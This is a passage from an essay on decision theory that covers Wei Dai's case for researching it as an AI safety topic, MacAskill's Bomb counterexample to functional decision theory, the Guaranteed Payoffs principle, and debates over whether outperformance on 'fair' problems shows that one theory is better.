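Dai agreed that the one solution would contain the other, but he thought it would be easier to start with the more general problem. He compared this to factoring a large number, where looking for an algorithm is much easier than trying to factor the number oneself. For example, someone who wants the factors of 8,051 can try dividing it by one prime after another, or she can look for a method that also works for other numbers. One such method is to write the number as a difference of two squares, a² − b², which equals (a − b)(a + b). Since 8,051 is 90² − 7², its factors are 83 and 97.

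But anyone can check this answer by multiplying 83 by 97, and philosophy has no equivalent check. In 2012 Yudkowsky had argued on similar grounds against having an AI answer philosophical questions that its makers couldn't answer. He said such questions are hard because nobody knows what procedure would give the right answer, not because they need more computation than a human mind can manage. Anyone who had the procedure could probably work out the answer with little computing power. He compared the plan to claiming to have written a program that would solve free will in a thousand years of processor time.

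Dai has argued for the opposite view and described two ways of proceeding. In a *white-box* approach, people come to understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm. In a *black-box* approach, the AI uses the minds of one or more human philosophers to help it with philosophical problems, and its builders never learn what doing philosophy consists of. In intermediate approaches, designers who partly understand philosophy build an AI that learns the rest from philosophers.

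Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against the white-box approach, which needs the procedure he says is missing. The black-box approach doesn't need it, but the AI would presumably inherit the philosophers' disagreements. A system built on the minds of three two-boxers and two one-boxers would still need a way to decide whether to take one box or both.

A commenter on Dai's post thought any such plan was circular, because people would need a safe AI to solve decision theory for them but would need to have solved decision theory to make the AI safe. Dai said he would prefer the world to agree not to build advanced AI until people had studied every aspect of its safety, but he didn't think we live in such a world. He thought that if people do build superintelligent AI, they will need it to do philosophy as well, or philosophy will fall disastrously far behind other kinds of progress. The commenter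 suggested alternatives, including banning AI and using limited systems to prevent anyone from building dangerous ones.

Dai discussed the same worry with Fin Moorhouse in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*. They asked, among other things, whether the most advanced AIs must be dangerously worse at philosophy and strategy than at coding, mathematics and science.

### Why decision theory in particular?

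Someone who accepts all this might still wonder why Dai chose decision theory. A commenter pointed out that work on many other subjects could teach people about philosophy, solve important puzzles or improve human reasoning. One such subject was the replication crisis, in which many published experiments failed to give the same results when repeated. The commenter found much of the discussion of it philosophically unsatisfying, and asked whether he should write up his thoughts as a contribution to AI safety. Some open problems in AI safety are also philosophical, and solving them would be directly useful.

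Dai replied that he had wanted to explain why he was still interested in decision theory although he wasn't optimistic about solving it, not to rank fields. He compared decision theory with other ways of reaching the same ends only after he had taken it up, and then added some of them to his research interests.

When pressed, he compared decision theory with the problem of telling whether a physical system is having a good or a bad experience, which also matters for AI. Decision theory seemed more tractable to him because a theory has to solve many problems at once, which makes progress easier to see. In most of philosophy, he thought, each camp prefers its own solution and the argument goes back and forth. He added that decision theory had shown little clear evidence of progress in recent years, which could count against this view.

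The history of FDT supports him only in part. A theory has to handle Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and the hitchhiker together, which rules out many simple proposals. But causal decision theorists don't accept that CDT gets Newcomb's problem wrong, so requiring a theory to solve many problems at once produces agreement only among people who already agree on what counts as a solution.

### Bensinger's statement and four arguments for the research

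Dai wrote his post partly in response to a 2018 post by Rob Bensinger explaining why MIRI worked on decision theory. Bensinger said MIRI was interested because counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination revealed "holes or anomalies in our current best understanding of what high-quality reasoning is", not because it aimed to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". He has also said that he doesn't mind if an AI comes to reason well by accident, as long as it is safe and its makers can see what matters for its safety. His main worry isn't that somebody will believe in CDT and build it into a machine.

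Bensinger thinks the strange and inconsistent behaviour that CDT and EDT prescribe shows that people have misunderstood something basic, even about the criterion of rightness. This conflicts with MacAskill's suggestion that FDT's supporters are mostly asking about decision procedures. If Bensinger is right, the two sides disagree about what makes a decision rational.

Dai said that Bensinger's post had already covered the intellectual puzzles but not the other three uses. He added that Bensinger either didn't share or chose not to stress the worry that human research won't settle decision theory well enough, so an AI will still need to make its own corrections.

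*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes four arguments for this kind of research. It discusses MIRI's wider agenda, which includes decision theory, logical uncertainty, and how an agent can reason about a world it is part of.

| Argument | What the research would provide | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some knowledge that helps with AI safety | It might advance AI's capabilities more than its safety |
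| Deconfusion | A clearer grasp of minds and agency, with or without an exact theory | Other research also reduces confusion, and inexact ideas may not help with real systems |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one advanced AI that people understand | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory, or the theory too costly to apply |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do | As for precise specification, but the theory has to cover every agent |

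Incidental utility is the easiest of these arguments to defend because it is the weakest claim. The other three all include the claim that nobody can align smarter-than-human AI without the research. MIRI's Yudkowsky has compared attempting alignment without it to aiming a rocket at the Moon before anyone had invented calculus. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who made the prediction argument, though critics seem to attribute it to MIRI's researchers. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, does accept it.

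They put Dai under incidental utility because he says decision theory can help people understand AI failures and doesn't claim it is better than other research. This fits his reply about not ranking fields, but it omits the first use he gives for the research. He thinks an AI's ability to do philosophy well matters more than its having any particular decision theory. If people learn how philosophy makes progress by working on decision theory, that work could be central to safety.

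Bensinger appears under deconfusion, although in the quoted statement he says only that there are gaps to fill. Abram Demski comes closer to the full argument when he says that AI safety work seems "fairly hopeless" while people are so confused about agency. But Demski also says he doesn't think there is a true decision theory out in the world to find. So he and Dai can share a research topic without agreeing on what a finished answer would look like, or whether there is one.

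The precise-specification argument comes closest to what Dai disclaims, because its supporters want a theory exact enough to build an agent from. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, doubted that such a theory would help. He pointed out that researchers already had exact mathematical models of an ideal learner and an ideal agent, and these hadn't seemed applicable to real AI systems.

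According to Rice and Manheim, Dai himself argued several times that decision theory research could do harm by advancing AI capabilities, and in 2012 he gave this as a reason he had stopped working on it. His 2019 list therefore isn't a recommendation that more people study the subject.

### UDT and the problems it raised

Dai has since written that UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever. One problem he lists is that UDT was made for an AI that knows its own source code. Such an agent can at least try to prove what other programs will do if it returns a given output. People don't know their own source code, and it isn't clear how they should reason about agents who think somewhat like them.

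In a discussion of this problem, one participant suggested that "decision" might just be a vague concept that people with limited knowledge still need to reason about. Someone following EDT could ask what to expect if her brain goes through the process she calls deciding to pay, without knowing the details of that process. She would still have to work out how strongly her decision is correlated with anybody else's.

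Counterfactuals are also on Dai's list. Jessica Taylor, who has written several posts on alternatives to FDT's counterpossibles, once proposed that an agent suppose its source code depends on its policy. She now thinks this works less well than she originally thought.

In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski raises the further difficulty that real agents may have no probabilities from before they observed anything, only a series of partly coherent beliefs. At times he has thought that updatelessness is doomed and that researchers need some other way to justify paying in counterfactual mugging.

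These difficulties don't make UDT a failure by the standard of Dai's list. He wanted to learn about rationality and make progress on puzzles, and a theory that exposes problems few people had noticed can help with both. But this also makes the list a lenient test, because almost any failed theory teaches people something. A supporter should therefore be able to say which questions UDT has made clearer, as well as how many new ones it has raised.

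### Why early researchers wanted an answer first

In 2026 a LessWrong user asked why the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, had thought decision theory had to be solved before anyone built a powerful AI. Dai had recently explained that, as he understood the concern, an AI with the wrong theory might give in to threats, lose commitment races or fail to cooperate with other AIs, and the result could be catastrophic. But the institute expected the first such AI to improve itself, so the user reasoned that the AI could presumably notice that its decision theory was losing and replace it.

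Yudkowsky answered that a CDT agent would turn itself into something stranger, which he calls Son-of-CDT, and not into an FDT agent. He had explained the danger in 2018 with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Suppose an agent that follows a theory like FDT predictably refuses anything less than $9.99. A CDT agent takes this refusal as given, offers $9.99 and keeps a cent. When it designs a successor, it again takes the other agent's policy as given, so the successor keeps a cent too.

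Michael Cohen, arguing with Yudkowsky, thought an aligned superintelligence that followed CDT would almost certainly turn out well. He asked how the other agent would decide which systems counted as successors of a CDT agent. An AI that follows FDT might also have a human creator whose ancestors reasoned causally, and it would be odd to offer that AI only a cent. Linda Linsefors added that the successor could hide its origins. Cohen also pointed out that the first unbounded AI might be able to prevent any rival from appearing, leaving no one to exploit it.

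Yudkowsky thought people could plausibly use a CDT agent for a first, limited task if it considered only a narrow range of things and couldn't freely rewrite itself. They would still need to understand FDT, the more advanced theory, to know which restrictions to impose. He compared this to trusting a programmer who chooses a simple sorting algorithm because she understands the harder one, rather than because it is the best she can manage. This resembles Dai's second use for the research, since in both cases people study a theory to learn how machines could go wrong without it.

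Others in the 2026 discussion disagreed about whether intelligent agents would converge on one decision theory. One participant thought decision theories were more like values than beliefs about the world, because CDT and EDT agents would rewrite themselves into different kinds of agents. Another replied that greater intelligence surely makes agents more likely to cooperate with their copies. But a CDT agent would arrange to cooperate only with copies that its commitment could influence, so the agreement might be limited to those cases.

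Dai's answer depends on the difference between reasoning with a decision theory and reasoning about one. A CDT agent that asks which successor would have the best effects uses CDT to judge the alternatives, so it keeps CDT's blind spots. An AI that does philosophy could ask whether "best effects" was the right test. Dai thinks the institute should ideally have aimed for such an AI, but warns that the AI might do the philosophy badly. He worries less that it would settle on CDT than that it would make a subtler mistake, such as simulating a rival for too long.

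The participant who compared decision theories to values suggested a more cautious design, in which an AI would avoid acts that make sense only under a decision theory people might later reject, and would help people work out what they think. This fits Dai's view in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that we are still very far from knowing what rationality and morality consist of, and that the most important thing for now is to keep our options open. In a commitment race, though, if an agent keeps its options open, its rival may commit first.

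## Whether a theory should say how to act once the outcomes are known

Dai wanted to know how people recognise a mistake in a decision theory. Many philosophers think they can immediately recognise one in FDT, because it sometimes requires an agent to take an option she knows is worse for her. Fixed-policy theories also require this of the hitchhiker, who must pay after she gets home even though she knows exactly what paying would cost her.

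### Guaranteed payoffs

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill proposes a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent should choose the act that gives her the most utility if she is certain which state the world is in and how much utility each act would give her. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory has to obey this principle. With no uncertainty left, the agent doesn't need any form of expected utility theory and can just compare the payoffs.

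Under CDT and EDT, an agent who knows the outcome of each act automatically chooses the act with the best one. If she is certain of a state S, both theories give S a probability of 1 whichever act she considers, so their formulas reduce to U(A and S), the utility of the act in that state. FDT's formula doesn't reduce this way, because an FDT agent still gives weight to states that she can see are not actual.

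In everyday choices, a fixed-policy agent obeys the principle too. MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found she prefers hummus. He worries that an agent who goes by her earlier probabilities will still choose avocado. Demski replies in the comments that her possible policies include eating whichever she turns out to like. That policy is better than always eating avocado, and it leads her to choose hummus. The theories disagree only when something, such as a predictor, has responded to what the agent would do.

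### Bomb

MacAskill's counterexample to FDT is called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it, she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box she would take, then put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right and nothing there if it took Left. The predictor makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. The predictor also left a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

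The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again. These details rule out the ordinary reasons for keeping to a policy that harms her, since she has no reputation to protect and no future dealings to consider.

MacAskill argues that an acceptable theory never tells an agent who is certain of the payoffs to take a lower one. The agent in Bomb is certain that taking Left means burning to death and taking Right means losing $100, and she would much rather lose the $100. FDT tells her to take Left, so MacAskill concludes that it is not an acceptable theory.

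FDT recommends Left because the agent is choosing what her decision function returns when its input is a bomb in Left. If it returns "Left", the simulation took Left too, and the box is almost certainly empty. Let D be the cost of her death in dollars. Judged before she sees the boxes, the two policies have these expected costs:

Take Left even if it holds a bomb: D × 10⁻²⁴

Take Right: $100

As a policy, Left has a lower expected cost than Right as long as D, the dollar value she places on her life, is less than 10²⁶. If she values her life at $10 million, the expected cost of the risk is far less than a trillionth of a cent. Once she has seen the bomb, Left costs D and Right costs $100, so Right is better if D is more than $100. For every value of D between $100 and 10²⁶ dollars, the best policy is therefore to take Left, but the best act after seeing the bomb is to take Right.

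People drive across town to save $100, at a much greater risk of dying on the way than one in 10²⁴, even though they might refuse to put a price on their lives.

### What the simulation sees

The story doesn't specify whether the simulated agent sees a bomb in Left. One commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that FDT's advice depends on this. The table gives the expected cost of three policies.

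| Policy | If the simulation sees a bomb | If the simulation sees an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Always take Left | D × 10⁻²⁴ | D × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Take Right if there is a bomb, Left if there isn't | About $100 | $100 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Always take Right | $100 | $100 |

If the simulation sees an empty box, the cautious policy in the middle row is best. The simulation takes Left, so the predictor leaves that box empty, and the real agent takes it without paying anything. If she sees a bomb, the predictor must have made a mistake, and she pays the $100. On this assumption about the simulation, FDT gives the same advice as CDT and EDT.

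MacAskill's objection therefore works only if the simulation sees a bomb. In that case, the agent's caution has a downside, because the predictor plants a bomb if the simulation sees one and takes Right.

### The defence of taking Left

People who would take Left almost never face the bomb. If eight billion of them each met the predictor once a second, they could expect the first death after about four million years. People who would take Right pay $100 nearly every time. Demski compares the complaint about the unlucky agent to that of a gambler who accepted a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, lost, and now calls the bet foolish.

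Demski grants that MacAskill describes the situation as it looks after the agent has seen the bomb, but argues that including the predictor's error rate implies that things could have gone otherwise. He thinks every decision problem should clearly specify how agents are put into it, which he calls the problem's *construction*. He judges agents by how well they do across all the situations the construction can produce. By that test, taking Left is best, using the probabilities given in the problem.

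Soares and Bensinger made a related point in 2017 when they wrote that decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent. Suppose that the predictor never makes mistakes. If the agent would take Left on seeing a bomb, the predictor predicts this and doesn't plant one, so she can never both face a bomb and take Left. Being the kind of agent who takes Left ensures that no bomb was ever planted, rather than defusing one that is already there.

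If making a bad situation impossible counts in favour of FDT, it should also count in favour of EDT. Critics blame EDT for giving bad advice in the smoking lesion problem, which assumes population statistics that EDT agents would never produce.

### When the bomb is certainly there

MacAskill's predictor sometimes makes mistakes, so an agent can see a bomb and take Left without contradiction. This happens to one agent in 10²⁴, and it kills her. A lower error rate would make such deaths rarer, but it wouldn't help an agent who already sees the bomb.

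A defender can still question whether she knows the bomb is real. The simulation sees a bomb too, so for all she can tell, she may be the simulation. If she is, taking Left harms nobody and saves the real agent $100. An agent who tends to take Left almost never meets a real bomb, but her simulation always sees one, so on seeing a bomb she should be nearly certain that she is the simulation. An agent who tends to take Right meets a real bomb almost every time, so she should think she is about as likely to be real as simulated.

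Suppose each of them cares about the real agent's money and reasons causally. The agent who expects to take Left will find that Left is better. The agent who expects to take Right weighs a 50% chance of saving someone $100 against a 50% chance of dying to save $100, and finds that Right is better if she values her life at more than $200. Each agent then favors the choice she already expects to make. An agent who cares only about herself will take Right whatever she expects to do, because she loses nothing by it if she is the simulation.

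MacAskill could also change the story so that the predictor works out the agent's choice on paper, without creating anything that has experiences. The agent can then be sure that she isn't a simulation and that the bomb is real. FDT still recommends Left, because the predictor computes the same function as the agent, on the same input.

FDT's advice changes if the agent learns about the mistake from something that the predictor left out of the calculation. Suppose an honest witness comes into the room only when the predictor has made a mistake, and tells the agent about it. The best policy in advance is to take Right when the witness appears and Left otherwise. This policy costs almost nothing, because the witness almost never appears, so FDT recommends Right when she sees the witness. It recommends Left only when all her evidence was also part of the predictor's calculation. She may be able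 to infer the mistake from knowing that she always takes Left, but the calculation would include the same inference, so it can't change FDT's recommendation.

Some people think nobody should ever be completely certain of a fact about the world, in which case Guaranteed Payoffs would never apply. MacAskill answers that an agent is certain of whatever is in her evidence, and that a similar principle would cover agents who are only nearly certain. In Bomb, she doesn't even need to be nearly certain to have a reason to avoid Left. If she values her life at $10 million and thinks the bomb has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real, taking Left has an expected cost of $1,000.

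So a defender of FDT has to reject Guaranteed Payoffs and hold that the agent should take Left even though she knows it will kill her, because taking Left belongs to the best policy. Most defenders have already rejected the principle in milder cases. It implies that the hitchhiker should not pay once she is home, and that an agent who sees a million dollars in a transparent box B should take both boxes. MacAskill therefore can't use the principle as common ground.

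But Bomb differs from the hitchhiker's case in more than its stakes. The hitchhiker who pays was rescued because she is someone who pays, whereas the agent who burns has gained nothing from being someone who takes Left. If she had been someone who takes Right, she would almost certainly have lived. Gauthier's later view would therefore let her abandon the policy, so someone can think that the hitchhiker should pay and that the agent in Bomb should take Right.

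### Two principles about making things worse

People argued about the case again in the comments on *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, an informal question session held in 2019. One participant, who leaned towards CDT, discussed two principles. According to the first, *Don't Make Things Worse*, it is not rational to make a decision that would definitely make things worse. Under the second, it is not rational to commit to a policy that will sometimes produce such decisions. The participant found the first very plausible and the second hardly plausible at all, and gave up the second because the two were inconsistent.

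As worded, Don't Make Things Worse and the ban on committing oneself to making things worse don't conflict in Bomb. An agent who takes Right whenever she sees a bomb satisfies both. They do conflict in the hitchhiker's case if the driver reads people perfectly and the traveller can bind herself to paying. Don't Make Things Worse requires her to bind herself, because declining would definitely leave her in the desert. The ban forbids it, because paying will definitely leave her $1,000 poorer when she gets home.

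In Bomb, no theory can both forbid every act that the agent knows to be worse than another and require her to follow the policy that was best when judged before the prediction. If she values her life at $10 million, the best policy is to take Left even when she sees a bomb there, but by then she knows that Left is worse than Right. A theory faces this conflict however it treats causes, evidence or mathematical functions. Even CDT recommends the policy of taking Left if the agent can choose her policy before the predictor runs the simulation.

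A theorist can avoid the contradiction by applying the two standards to different things. On MacAskill's global CDT, acquiring the disposition to take Left would have been right, but taking Left is wrong. The theory is therefore *self-effacing*, meaning that by its own standards, people should adopt a way of deciding that will sometimes lead them to act irrationally.

The participant who leaned towards CDT was happy with that and used a variant of Bomb to explain why. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a transparent box if he expects the agent to open it and a bomb if he expects her not to. He is wrong about once in a trillion cases. Beforehand, someone offers her a pill that will make her open the box whatever she sees. The pill is worth almost $1,000,000 to her, since the added risk of death costs her only a thousandth of a cent if she values her life at $10 million. The participant thought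 it rational to take the pill and deeply irrational to open a box with a visible bomb in it, and did not find it odd to believe both.

A defender of FDT replied that CDT then loses what made it attractive, because a CDT agent who can rewrite herself will adopt a procedure that sometimes makes things worse. The defender thought such an agent might as well follow UDT from the start. The participant answered that Don't Make Things Worse applies only to decisions, so a rational agent may still acquire a procedure that violates it.

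Another person in the discussion doubted that people's intuitions are this precise. It sounds just as obvious that a *rational person* would not make a decision that would definitely make things worse. But this is a claim about people, and by CDT's own standards, a rational person might have taken the pill. If both claims seem equally obvious to people, their intuition supports CDT less than it first appears to.

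Another comment suggested that updating changes what the agent cares about. Before she looks, she cares about what happens if there is a bomb and if there isn't. Once she sees the bomb, she no longer cares about the possibility without one, so the act she wanted earlier now seems to her a pure loss. A causal decision theorist would say instead that, like the hitchhiker, she wants the same things as before and has only learned something.

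### Knowing what will happen

The agent in Bomb knows what each option would bring about. An agent can also know what *will* happen without knowing what each option would bring about, and the two are easy to confuse. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* discusses agents who learn about the future from an oracle. The oracle sees the future much as other people see the present, so future events cause her reports about them. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent's choice doesn't cause the forecast.

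In Gallow's simplest case, an agent can take either $1 or $100, and the oracle tells her that she will take the $1. Gallow thinks she should take the $100, because the oracle's report hasn't changed what she wants or what either option would give her. If she takes the $100, either the oracle was wrong or she misremembered what she heard. Gallow compares her to someone who knows he will sleep through an important meeting and concludes that he has no reason to get up. He knows he will miss it only because he expects to choose badly, so he shouldn't rely on that knowledge when he decides what to do.

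This is close to the idea that a decision can make the agent's apparent situation inconsistent. Taking the $100 makes a report about the agent's own choice false. A defender of FDT might hope to treat the bomb in the same way, but in Bomb the agent's evidence for the bomb is that she can see it, and she would still see it as she reached for Left.

Gallow thinks that she should use the known outcome if it doesn't depend on her choice. Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins her $100 on heads and loses her $50 on tails, so it is worth $25 on average. The oracle announces that the coin will land tails. On some versions of CDT, she should bet anyway, because they keep using the coin's 50% chance. Gallow's version holds fixed everything that her choice doesn't affect, including how the coin will land, so the bet is worth −$50 and she should refuse. A fixed-policy agent also refuses, because the policy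 of betting only if the oracle announces heads is worth $50 in advance.

In another, harder case of Gallow's, the oracle tells a pauper that he will survive tomorrow's battle. Armour would cost his life savings and raise his chance of surviving from 10% to 90%. The prediction doesn't show that he would survive without the armour, because the oracle didn't tell him that he would survive *whatever he did*. If he buys the armour and survives, it probably saved his life.

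Gallow gives the outcomes these values:

| | Survives | Dies |
|---|---|---|
| Buys armour | 10 | 0 |
| Keeps his savings | 11 | 1 |

CDT's advice then depends on what the pauper expects to do. If he is sure he will buy the armour, buying is worth 10 and going without is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. If he is sure he won't, going without is worth 11 and buying is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under CDT, he should buy if he thinks he is more than 20% likely to do so, and otherwise keep his savings. Gallow considers this a real problem for CDT, but an old one that also arises without an oracle, as in the Death in Damascus case.

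Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply here, because the pauper knows that he will survive but not what would happen if he chose differently. An EDT agent treats his fate as settled. He keeps his savings whether the oracle announces that he will survive (11 is more than 10) or that he will die (1 is more than 0), so he never buys armour and survives one battle in ten. Someone who compared policies before hearing the oracle would value always buying at 9 and never buying at 2, so he would always buy and would survive nine battles in ten. Ignoring a known outcome seems sensible here, and no predictor is involved.

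### Whether a theory has anything left to add

A decision theory still has a role when an agent knows what every option would give her. MacAskill and FDT's supporters know, as she does, which box has the bomb in it, but they disagree about what she should do. Telling her to go by the known payoffs is itself a recommendation, and Guaranteed Payoffs states it.

One LessWrong commenter argued that a theorist can only list the possible worlds and how well the agent does in each. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who keeps her $100 lives in a better world than one who pays, whatever the predictor says. The commenter didn't mean this as advice, since on this view agents find out which world they live in but can't affect it. The other side replied that the commenter presumably still wanted useful advice in everyday life, and the commenter agreed. The two sides were also already arguing about whether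 to count the worlds where the coin landed heads. Refusing looks better if the list leaves those worlds out and paying looks better if it includes them, so the list alone can't settle the case.

In the discussion under Shlegeris's session, somebody asked what was left to dispute once both sides agreed that CDT doesn't make things worse and that UDT is the better general policy. The questioner compared looking for a single correct criterion to looking for a perfect voting system, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved can't exist. Perhaps people have several requirements for a criterion of rationality, and no criterion meets them all. The participant who leaned towards CDT thought it more natural to give up one of the requirements and keep looking for the correct criterion, as someone might still believe in right and wrong after finding that two of her moral principles conflict.

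How much this matters depends on what the theory is for. A standard for judging acts has to answer the question in Bomb, and Guaranteed Payoffs gives the answer most people find obvious. A theory meant to guide an agent during a decision adds little once she knows the payoffs, but it can help her work out whether she knows them, as the pauper's case shows. Someone with Weatherson's interest in explanation would ask what people actually do when they see the bomb. Dai wants to understand why people who agree about all the payoffs and probabilities still disagree about the choice, so the case is useful to him even if nobody settles it.

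Someone who is choosing a policy or designing an agent has to decide in advance what the agent will do if it sees a bomb. On MacAskill's figures, she should choose Left, but she would have to trust an error rate of one in 10²⁴, which nobody could check. The story about the predictor might be false, and somebody might simply have put a bomb in the box. If she values the agent's survival at $10 million, the chance of this has to be below one in 100,000 before Left is worth choosing to save $100. In any situation she could realistically expect, she should build an agent that takes Right, and a fixed-policy theorist can agree with her. MacAskill's objection still applies to the case as he describes it, where the agent knows that the story is true.

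## Whether doing better shows that a theory is better

The defence of taking Left in Bomb relies on how people fare overall, since nearly everyone who would take Left keeps both her life and her $100. FDT's supporters argue this way about most of their cases, saying that FDT must be the better theory because agents who follow it end up richer than agents who follow CDT or EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares promote their theory largely through claims about how much utility its followers get. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also defends FDT, claiming that FDT agents outperform CDT and EDT agents when accurate predictors are around.

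The argument is attractive because people make decisions to get what they want. If one theory's followers reliably get more of what they want, complaints about their reasoning can look like excuses for doing worse.

### The reply that irrationality gets rewarded

The argument is older than FDT. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem have long asked those who take both why they aren't rich. Gibbard and Harper answered in 1978 that if somebody is good at predicting behaviour and pays handsomely for irrationality, irrational people will do well.

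Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers each meet a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers are far richer on average. But among people whose boxes had the same contents, two-boxers are always $1,000 richer. A causal decision theorist thinks the second comparison is the right one, because nobody's choice affected what was in the boxes.

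In a reply to a reader of *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz proposes asking which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better by this test, although selfish FDT agents often do better on average across the population. He admits that he can't prove his test is the better one.

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* mocks the idea of crediting a theory with results its followers couldn't choose. In its example, a woman has fallen off the Empire State Building and is passing the fifth floor. "Floating Decision Theory", which is otherwise the same as CDT, recommends that she float to the ground. She would be better off floating, but the theory deserves no credit for recommending it. A causal decision theorist can likewise say that someone facing an empty box would be better off leaving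 with a million but can't choose to. The comparison isn't quite fair to one-boxers, though, because nearly all of them do get the million, while nobody ever floats.

The reply about rewarding irrationality also applies only if somebody hands out the rewards. Schwarz and a reader worked out a case in which nobody does. Three pilots control a plane by majority vote. They have the same data and reason in the same way, and they all know this. If one of them has malfunctioned, which is very rare, they should divert to the nearest airport. Otherwise they should fly on.

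Each pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which can happen only if one of them has malfunctioned, and in that case she would want to divert. Under CDT, it therefore seems that she should vote to divert, and three pilots who follow CDT will divert on every flight. Under EDT, they should fly on. Schwarz called the result perplexing at first glance, and noted that a case like this would be relatively easy to set up.

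No one in this case rewards the pilots for being irrational. A causal decision theorist can still say that each pilot voted correctly given how the others voted, but she can't blame the result on a strange predictor.

### Which problems are fair

A law that punished everyone who believed in FDT would leave FDT's followers worse off, but, as in MacAskill's example of burnings at the stake, that wouldn't refute the theory. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a recipe for constructing, for any decision theory, a problem in which some other theory outperforms it. So if doing worse on one problem were enough to refute a theory, every decision theory would be refuted.

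Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to *fair* problems, in which the payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do, not on which decision theory she follows. In the version that Schwarz refereed, the agent's beliefs must also be accurate, and the outcome can depend only on her actual and counterfactual behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". They claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT on such problems, and often better.

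The law fails this test. Newcomb's problem seems to pass it, because the predictor doesn't care why anyone takes one box.

The phrase about the dilemma at hand excludes a case that critics often raise. Suppose a second predictor gives $1,000,000 to everyone who *would* take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and nothing to anyone else. This predictor also responds to behaviour, and it makes two-boxers the rich ones, but the behaviour it rewards belongs to a different problem. Two-boxers have nothing to decide when they receive this money, so their wealth is weak evidence of how well they choose.

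Even in a fair problem, which agents do better can depend on whom we count. Suppose a perfect predictor lets every two-boxer play Newcomb's game but admits only one in 10,000 one-boxers. Among the people who play, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,000. Among everyone who might have played, one-boxers average $100 and two-boxers still get $1,000. An FDT agent who knows the admission rule takes both boxes, even though every one-boxer who plays gets $999,000 more than she does. So FDT's supporters can't just count the winnings of the people who play either.

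### Two sisters and a dog walker

Schwarz thinks people who follow FDT can do badly even when no one is targeting them. In his Procreation case, a woman who follows FDT has children, although they make her miserable, because she believes her father followed FDT when he faced the same choice. In the figures used earlier, a life with children is worth 20 to her and a childless life is worth 100.

Suppose she has a sister who wants the same things but follows CDT. They have the same father, and both exist. The FDT sister has children and gets 20, while the CDT sister stays childless and gets 100. Their father didn't base his choice on which theory each daughter would adopt.

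A reader of Schwarz's essay objected that followers of the two theories face different choices, the CDT agent between a good life and a miserable one, and the FDT agent between a miserable life and no life at all. But the FDT sister faces that second choice only if FDT is right about how her father's decision depends on hers. Someone who rejects FDT will say that both sisters had the same options and the FDT sister picked the worse one.

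The same discussion includes a simpler case. Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday for walking her dog, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that before paying him she had worked out what FDT would recommend in his position. She found that it recommends returning the $9, and this amused her so much that she paid him $20. Otherwise she would have paid $10.

If Fred follows FDT, he compares $20 − $9 = $11 with the $10 he would have received had FDT recommended keeping the money, so he hands over the $9. If he follows CDT, he keeps all $20 and ends up $9 richer than if he followed FDT. Yet the problem looks fair in the usual sense, because Alice never asked which theory Fred follows and would have paid him the same amount on Monday in either case.

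A defender of FDT could answer that the payment depends on what FDT's function returns, and that this counts as Fred's own behaviour only if he follows FDT. On this view, the two Freds face different problems. But the defender is then relying on FDT's account of what depends on an agent to decide which problems are fair, and using those problems to argue for FDT.

Schwarz makes this complaint about fairness in general. If "depends on" means evidential dependence, EDT will often outperform FDT on fair problems. Causal decision theorists can insist that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome depends on a box's contents, which the agent can't control.

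One of Schwarz's readers suggested settling the matter with *unit tests*, the short programs that programmers use to check whether a piece of code gives the right result. Each thought experiment would be written as a program that takes a strategy and returns a score, and a theory would pass if it supplied the strategy with the highest score. The reader claimed that only FDT passes every test. Schwarz replied that somebody has to decide what counts as passing.

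Fred's case supports Schwarz. The programmer could have Alice's calculation on Monday use the strategy under test, in which case returning the money scores $11 and keeping it scores $10. Or the programmer could have Alice consult FDT whatever strategy is under test, in which case returning the money still scores $11 but keeping it scores $20. Both versions of the code are precise, but the programmer has to choose between them before running the test.

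### Why nobody has a neutral measure

Caspar Oesterheld argues that people have no agreed measure of which theory does better, even in a single problem. He suspects that choosing a measure is about as hard as choosing a decision theory, because it is easy to match each plausible measure with a theory it favours.

In Newcomb's problem, EDT's supporters judge an act by how well people who perform it can expect to do, and by that measure taking one box is better. CDT's supporters compare the acts while holding the contents of the boxes fixed, so taking both is better. Each theory does better by its own measure because following the theory means maximising that measure.

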